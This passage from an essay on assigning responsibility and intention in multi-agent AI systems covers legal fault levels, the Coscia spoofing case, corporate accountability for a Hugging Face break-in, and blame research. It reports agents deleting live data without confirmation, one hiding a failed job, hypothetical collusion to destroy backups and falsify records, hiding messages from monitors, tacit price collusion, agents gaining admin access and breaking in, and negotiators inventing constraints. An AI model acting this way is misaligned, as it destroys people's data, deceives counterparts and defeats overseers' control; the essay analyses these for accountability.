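The theorem shows that a problem can arise under any such procedure, not that it always does. Braham and van Hees would give up the guarantee of equal responsibility, because people who know that someone will be responsible have a reason to prevent the harm from happening again. They reject dictators, partly because concentrated power is dangerous in human institutions, but that objection is much weaker for a program that schedules jobs. The company could give one scheduler complete control of the server's load, though the company would then depend on that scheduler working.

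### Group intentions

Another way to fill a void is to hold the group itself responsible. *An Axiomatic Approach to Formalized Responsibility Ascription* (2021) treats "some group is responsible" and "some individual is responsible" as separate requirements, so a system can meet one without the other. Pettit warns that if nobody can hold groups responsible, no one will answer for some wrongs. The hiring committee example also gives a reason to speak of group intentions. The committee has a procedure for reaching decisions and acts on the results, and its decision to invite the candidate matches no member's own judgement.

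The server agents have no procedure, common plan or messages, so they did not together intend to overload the server. Saying that they together intended to write three reports adds nothing to their individual records. Braham and van Hees note that all the players in a failed meeting could together have brought about any outcome, but agents can be able to prevent an outcome without having any intention about it. In practice, an engineer who can blame "the system" may stop looking for the people who could have changed it.

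A sensible test for group intention is whether the members act on a shared plan and adjust their parts to it. The attack on Hugging Face came closer to meeting this test than the server failure, since one agent in the attack assigned work to others. An investigator can look for a shared plan in messages or files. If there is none, attributing an intention to the group mostly means that the group should have coordinated, which Friedenberg and Halpern's measure expresses more exactly.

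### How an aim changes on the way

Sometimes somebody did have the right aim, but it did not reach the agent that acted. Suppose that on the evening of the lost database an engineer had told the planner to "free space safely". The log begins with the planner's own request, "free 200 GB on disk 2", so the word "safely" does not appear in it. A record of each hand-off might look like this for the mistaken cleaner:

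| Agent | Received | How it understood this | Passed on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner, 22:04 | "Free space safely" | Disk 2 is nearly full; 200 GB is enough; the cleaner knows what is safe to delete | "Free 200 GB on disk 2" |
| Cleaner, 22:07 | "Free 200 GB on disk 2" | Any large folder that looks temporary can go | Command to delete /disk2/shop_tmp |

The planner dropped the word because it assumed that the cleaner would be careful. Neither agent had a bad goal. The company would probably blame only the cleaner if it didn't have the planner's row, which shows that nobody told the cleaner to protect anything. That omission might matter for the cleaner that accepted the loss, which might have ranked the data higher if the request had mentioned safety, but it would matter much less for the one hiding a failed job.

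*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) recommends logging both each message and what the agent receiving it inferred. The report, which Australia's industry department commissioned from the Gradient Institute, cites a study in which roughly one in three failures of multi-agent systems came from poor coordination between agents. It also recommends that agents communicate through fixed forms instead of free text. In its example, a contractor asks a chatbot for a flight to a conference in Sydney. The chatbot passes on a sentence that omits the departure airport and the cabin class. The booking agent assumes that the traveller is an executive from head office and books a business-class seat from the wrong city. With a form, the booking agent would have found two empty fields and asked for the missing details.

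If the planner's form had a field for "data that must survive", an empty field could have stopped the cleaner in the same way. But the reader of a form may not understand a word as the writer meant it. Reid and colleagues point out that two organisations may use a field called "deadline" differently, and a planner could write "safely" and mean only that the shop should stay open.

### Diffuse causation

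Reid and colleagues distinguish causal attribution, which identifies the agent that caused an outcome, from principal attribution, which identifies who authorised that agent. Principal attribution fails if several people share one account, if an agent serves several people without recording who set each task, or if nothing links the agent's identity to an owner. Existing identity standards can close these gaps.

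Causal attribution can fail in three ways:

- **Traceability:** the record of events is incomplete or scattered.
- **Classification:** the record is complete, but the decisive step is hard to identify.
- **Diffuse causation:** no decisive step exists, because the harm came from many actions that were each reasonable.

Reid and colleagues say that better record-keeping can deal with traceability and classification, but they are too hopeful about classification, since Chen and colleagues' method usually picked the wrong step even with a full record and replay. Reid and colleagues are right that better records cannot resolve diffuse causation, where the only accurate answer names all the agents together. If fifty agents had each added 2 to the server's load, the load would have reached 120, and ten of them would have had to hold back to save the server. Each would have a degree of responsibility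 of 1/10, and even a perfect record would contain no decisive step.

Records can still show the pattern of interactions that led to the outcome. Nian and colleagues note that when harm comes from joint behaviour, an auditor has to recover a network of interactions rather than a single chain of requests. *Adaptive Accountability in Networked MAS* (Alqithami, 2025) describes software that builds such a network from events, estimates each agent's influence with a version of the Shapley value, and adjusts the rewards or rules of the most influential agents. The software uses no record of intentions. In 87,480 simulated runs, it reduced the share of harmful interactions in 96% of the settings tested, but the median reduction was only 11.9%. It was much better at finding agents that the researchers had made hostile, which is an easier task because particular agents are at fault.

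Reid and colleagues suggest deciding beforehand which person or role will answer for the system, because nobody can identify a decisive step afterwards. For the server, that could be whoever owns its capacity limit.

### Lost, hidden and missing aims

Recorded intentions help when someone had a relevant aim that the event log does not show. A lost instruction is the easiest case, because agents that drop a word by accident have no reason to falsify the record. Hidden agreements are harder. Suppose the cleaner and the backup agent had agreed to destroy every copy of the botched compression output, one by deleting the folder and the other by deleting the old backup. The log would contain the same two deletions. Honest intention records would connect them, but the agents would have a reason to falsify those records. An investigator might learn more from the messages the agents needed to divide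 the work, although Reid and colleagues warn that monitored agents may learn to hide messages in innocent-looking text.

Some collusion involves no agreement. Agents that set prices for competing shops might learn to keep prices high just by reacting to one another. Each agent could accurately record its goal as maximizing its own shop's profit, and there would be no record of the customers who paid too much.

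The server agents' intentions would also be useless for finding a culprit, but sharing them in time could have prevented the failure. If each agent had been required to post "I will add 30" and read the earlier posts before starting, the last one would have calculated a load of 110 and waited.

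## Whether law and ordinary judgement need intention

When three agents crash a server that none of them meant to overload, the company that runs them may still have to compensate its customers. Serious crimes usually require intention or something close to it, but a program cannot commit a crime because it is not a legal person. Criminal courts therefore consider the intentions of people, and an agent's aims matter mainly when they help to judge the people behind it.

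### Levels of fault

Criminal law grades fault by what the accused wanted, knew or should have known. The Model Penal Code, a template that many US states have adapted, defines four levels. Ashton (2021), in *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms*, compares them with English law and adds strict liability, which requires only proof of harm. Each crime has a minimum level of fault. Roughly, killing someone on purpose is murder, while killing recklessly is manslaughter.

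If the three cleaners were people, their fault for the loss of the customer data might look like this:

| Level | What it requires | Cleaner |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Acting in order to cause the result | None of the three |
| Knowledge | Being practically certain that the act will cause it | The one that accepted the loss, if it was sure the data would go |
| Recklessness | Knowingly ignoring a substantial and unjustifiable risk | The one hiding a failed job, if it realised the folder might hold live data |
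| Negligence | Failing to notice a risk that one should have noticed | The mistaken one, if a careful person would have looked inside the folder |
| Strict liability | Causing the harm | All three |

Small changes in what a cleaner believed would move it to another row. If the cleaner that accepted the loss put the chance of loss at 0.9, it was not practically certain, so it was only reckless. If the hiding cleaner never thought about what else was in the folder, it was at most negligent about the customer data, although it had the worst motive. It purposely destroyed the botched output, but that is a different result.

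English courts can also treat some side effects as intended. In a standard example, a man puts a bomb on an aircraft to collect the insurance money. He does not aim to kill the passengers, but knows they will almost certainly die if the bomb goes off. Lawyers call this oblique intent, and it can be enough for murder. By the same reasoning, a cleaner that knew it was deleting the live database intended to delete it. Under the definitions of Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner and of Ward and colleagues, a side effect is never intended. An expert who used those definitions to tell an English court that the cleaner "did not intend" the deletion could seriously mislead the court.

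### A trader and his program

US prosecutors have already had to prove what a person intended by a program's actions. In 2010 Congress made spoofing a crime, defined as placing an order in a commodities market with the intent to cancel it before anyone trades on it. In *USA v. Michael Coscia*, Judge Ripple (2017) describes how Coscia used two specially written programs to do this for about ten weeks in 2011.

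In one round, Coscia wanted to sell five copper contracts for slightly more than the market price. His software offered them for sale, then placed much larger orders to buy at rising prices. The apparent demand pushed the price up, and the five contracts sold. The software then offered 184 contracts for sale to push the price down, bought five back for less, and immediately cancelled the large orders. The round took about two-thirds of a second. Coscia repeated the process tens of thousands of times and made $1.4 million.

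The trading records showed an unusual pattern:

| Measure | Coscia | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Large orders filled, Chicago Mercantile Exchange | 0.08% | 35.61% of his small orders |
| Large orders filled, Intercontinental Exchange | 0.5% | About 52% of his small orders |
| Large orders open for more than a second | 0.57% | 65% for other high-frequency traders |
| Average order size as a share of average trade size | 1,592% | 91–264% for other traders |

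Cancelling orders is not a crime, and Coscia pointed out that high-frequency traders cancel 98% of theirs. A legitimate trader may place an order that lapses if nobody fills it immediately. Prosecutors had to prove that Coscia already intended to cancel his large orders when he placed them.

The design of the software provided much of that proof. Its designer, Jeremiah Park, testified that Coscia had asked for something that would act "like a decoy" and "pump" the market. The software cancelled a large order when a set time had passed (usually milliseconds), as soon as someone filled part of it, or once the small order had gone through. The second rule is hard to explain if Coscia wanted the large orders filled. The third resembles the change that Ward and colleagues look for in their behavioural test, because the software withdrew the large orders once they had served their purpose. When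 regulators asked why the small orders had no such rules, Coscia said, "That's just how it was programmed."

A jury convicted him, and he received a three-year sentence. Upholding the conviction, Ripple wrote that no single piece of evidence necessarily established spoofing but that the evidence as a whole was enough. The appeal court decided only that a reasonable jury could have found the intent, without ruling out every other explanation.

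The case supports the view that investigators can infer intentions, since the cancellation rules were evidence of a purpose that Coscia denied. It also supports recording intentions, because his instructions to Park were the most direct evidence of what he wanted. Both kinds of evidence concerned a person's plan. If a program had learned by itself that placing and cancelling large orders made money, the trading records could look the same, but there would be no instructions to a designer. Ashton notes that crimes defined by the actor's purpose are hard to prosecute when the actor is an algorithm.

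A Singapore court faced a simpler version of this problem in *Quoine v B2C2*. A fault at a cryptocurrency exchange left a trading program with an almost empty market, so the program traded at a fallback price that its programmer had set nine months earlier, about 250 times the going rate. The exchange cancelled the trades and argued that the contracts were void because of a mistake. Because the programs were deterministic (the same input always produced the same output), the court considered what the programmer had known when writing the code. It found no proof that the programmer knew other traders would accept the price only by mistake, and rejected the exchange's argument. This approach would be much harder to apply to a language-model agent, whose behaviour comes largely from training.

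### Definitions of intent for algorithms

Ashton proposes legal definitions that a court could apply to the algorithm itself:

- **Direct intent:** the agent had other options, could foresee the result and aimed at it. The result need not have been likely.
- **Means-end intent:** the result was a necessary step towards something the agent directly intended.
- **Oblique intent:** the agent was almost certain that the result would follow from its action, or would follow if it achieved its aim.
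- **Ulterior intent:** the agent is committed to acting in a certain way later if particular conditions arise.

The definition of direct intent is too broad if read literally. It treats a result as an implicit aim if the agent could have done something it thought less likely to cause that result. The mistaken cleaner gave the deletion a 2% chance of losing the customer data and could have asked a person at no risk, so it would count as having directly intended the loss. Ashton advises care in inferring aims from actions, and remarks that an autonomous car that always chose the action least likely to cause harm might never leave the garage. Requiring an explicit aim would solve the problem, but investigators often have no direct evidence of one.

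Oblique intent is more practical because a court does not have to identify exactly what the agent was aiming at. It also suits the harm Ashton thinks most likely, in which an algorithm pursues an ordinary goal and does damage as a side effect. A court would still need to know what the algorithm expected. Ashton thinks this is easier to discover for an algorithm than for a human defendant, and quotes a trial judge who told a jury that "you cannot take the top of a man's head off". That advantage is much smaller for a language model than for a BDI agent.

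Even a clear finding about the algorithm would not be enough to convict its owner, because people can be accessories only to a crime that someone else has committed, and a program's action is not a crime. Ashton argues that the finding could still be evidence of the owner's state of mind, because the owner could less easily deny knowing what the program was likely to do. Courts sometimes treat people who deliberately avoided learning something as if they knew it.

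Definitions like these could also be useful before any harm occurs. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes designing AI agents to obey human laws. An agent designed to avoid spoofing would need some way to check whether it intends to cancel an order, since only that intention separates a spoofed order from a lawful one.

### Judging the people behind the agent

Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, think courts should use two methods they already apply to people and companies, rather than look for intentions inside programs. Courts could presume that a program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. They could also hold the people who design, maintain and use the program to a standard of reasonable care, even where the law would normally require recklessness, knowledge or purpose.

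Ayres and Balkin argue that the law considers a person's actual state of mind partly to protect freedom. In the US, for example, a public figure who sues for defamation must prove that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Without this rule, people might be afraid to say things that are true and useful. A program has no freedom to protect, so if a chatbot invents a list of crimes that someone never committed, Ayres and Balkin would have the court consider whether its designers had tested it and filtered its output with reasonable care. They add that a company should not be able to reduce its duty of care by replacing an employee with a program.

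A court that followed this proposal would not need to know which of the three cleaners deleted the folder. The company would have to explain why it let a program delete live data without confirmation, and the cleaner's supplier might have to explain how it tested the program. This is the law of negligence, which Du and Chen used as the model for Audita's reports. It seems clearly better for compensating customers than a long inquiry into the cleaner's aims.

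It is harder to accept for criminal punishment, because a manager who was only careless could be liable for an offence that would require purpose if she had committed it herself. The argument from freedom does not justify this, because the manager has freedom to lose even if the program does not.

Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, avoid this problem by applying recklessness to the decision to deploy a system. Under their proposal, people who knew of a substantial and unjustifiable risk and went ahead without adequate safeguards would be criminally liable, even if nobody foresaw the particular harm. They also suggest narrow offences for creating such risks, which could apply before any harm occurs. In most cases, though, they prefer civil claims and regulation to criminal law.

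Gervais and Nay think legal intent has always depended on more than what is in someone's mind. In one well-known case, a man said he was joking when he signed a contract to sell his farm, but the court enforced it because his words and conduct had reasonably conveyed a real offer. On this account, a court can treat a program's action as intentional for a particular legal purpose without deciding whether the program has a mind. Burgess's Downstream Principle also avoids that question, but it assigns responsibility according to who could have refused.

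### What managers decided and could foresee

Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, criticise the public discussion of the Hugging Face incident because a focus on the agents can draw attention away from the people in charge. Several US authorities are investigating the incident, including a Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and state attorneys general. Nguyen and colleagues argue that an inquiry that starts with the model's behaviour may build "the company's defense for it", because the harm then looks like a novel accident. They would start with what OpenAI's managers decided.

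Their list of those decisions covers 64 days, from the first warning signs on 26 May to 29 July. On 5 July, for example, an alert showed that someone or something had gained administrator access to the software store the agents were using as a message board. OpenAI made partial repairs and resumed the tests on 7 July, days before the break-in. It did not shut down the research models until 23 July, three days after linking them to the break-in, and on 29 July it found one version still running.

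Singh (2026), in *Detecting AI Agent Failures Is Not Enough to Govern Them*, adds that the staff who led the later security response did not know about the message board. If so, they could not have consciously ignored the risk it posed, although the company may have been negligent in failing to pass on the warning. Gervais and Nay explain that courts can convict a corporation by adding together what its people knew, so a court might also look beyond individual employees. Singh wants companies to record the evidence and reasons for any decision to restart such tests. That would extend the argument for recorded intentions from agents to the people who run them, who can be held legally responsible.

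Nguyen and colleagues are right about where an inquiry into the company should start. But they go too far in saying that model outputs do not reflect any independent intent, knowledge or agency, if this means that investigators can ignore what the agents were trying to do. The agents' aims mattered for some of OpenAI's repairs, such as its plan to reward models for recognising broken tasks. Those aims also help show what managers could have foreseen, because an alert about a message board is much more serious if staff know that the agents using it tend to work around obstacles.

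Gervais and Nay tested this kind of foreseeability. In 100 simulated negotiations, they gave agents objectives but no tactics, and the agents invented budget limits and claimed cost constraints that were not in their instructions. In a separate experiment, agents kept pursuing their objectives despite a series of failures. Gervais and Nay conclude that a company that knows of such results cannot easily call similar behaviour an accident. The experiments are limited evidence, because they took place in controlled conditions and Claude Code, an AI coding agent, designed, ran and provisionally evaluated them with little human direction. But the legal argument depends only on evidence that managers knew how their agents behaved, which a company's own tests could provide.

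### How people assign blame

Jurors and customers also use ordinary judgement on these questions. Cushman (2008) tested how far that judgement depends on intention in *Crime and punishment*. In one of his stories, Jenny welds a piece of metal that her partner is holding. The versions differ in whether she wants to burn her partner's hand, whether she thinks the welding will burn it, and whether it does. Online volunteers each read eight such stories and gave ratings from 1 to 7. The first three experiments had 1,120 participants, with 160 for each combination of question and story type.

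The table shows how much of the variation in average ratings each factor explained in the first two experiments.

| Question | Belief that harm would occur | Desire for harm | Whether harm occurred |
|---|---|---|---|
| How wrong was it? | 62% | 21% | 3% |
| Was it permissible? | 63% | 21% | 3% |
| How much blame? | 50% | 13% | 22% |
| How much punishment? | 38% | 30% | 20% |

The outcome mattered much more for blame and punishment than for wrongness, but what the person believed mattered most for all four questions. People who judged the cleaners this way would treat the one that accepted the loss much more harshly than the mistaken one, even though neither wanted the data to disappear. This is another reason to record an agent's beliefs as well as its goals. The exact percentages depend on the stories. Cushman also told his readers what each person thought, whereas an investigator usually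 has to work that out.

In the third experiment, harm always occurred, but sometimes from another cause. For instance, Jenny's partner let go in time and then picked up a different piece of hot metal. Whether Jenny had caused the burn now explained 56% of the variation in blame, and her belief only 25%. When someone had tried and failed to do harm, people also blamed them less if the victim was hurt in another way than if nobody was hurt. If this applies to programs, an archiver that meant to destroy the database would receive less blame if the cleaner deleted it first than if the data survived. A company deciding whether to run the archiver again should not judge it more leniently because the cleaner acted first.

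The difference between a means and a side effect also affects ordinary judgement. Cushman and Young (2011) report that people judge harm worse when it is a necessary means to a greater good than when it is a side effect, because this difference affects whether they think the harm was intended. But Young and Saxe (2011) caution that intention may not affect all moral judgements. According to Kupfer's *Mental states* (2026), outcomes can also influence what people think someone intended. To reduce this effect, a company could have someone assess the cleaner's 22:06 entry before learning that the data were lost.

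César Hidalgo and colleagues argue in *How Humans Judge Machines* (2021) that people tend to judge humans by their intentions and machines by their outcomes. If that is right, an accurate record of the cleaner's mistake might do little to reduce public anger about the lost data. *Guilty Artificial Minds* (Stuart and Kneer, 2021) found, however, that people are willing to attribute guilty states of mind to AI systems, and it warns that this could shift blame away from a system's owners, users or designers.

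The way an investigator describes an agent could encourage that shift. Kneer and Stuart (2021), in *Playing the Blame Game with Robots*, cite warnings that psychological language about AI can lead to "premature conclusions of ethical or legal significance". Saying "the cleaner knew" might be accurate if it means only that the cleaner's records contained the belief, but a jury could easily take it to mean more. It would be safer to describe what the records contained and name the people who had given the cleaner permission to delete live data.
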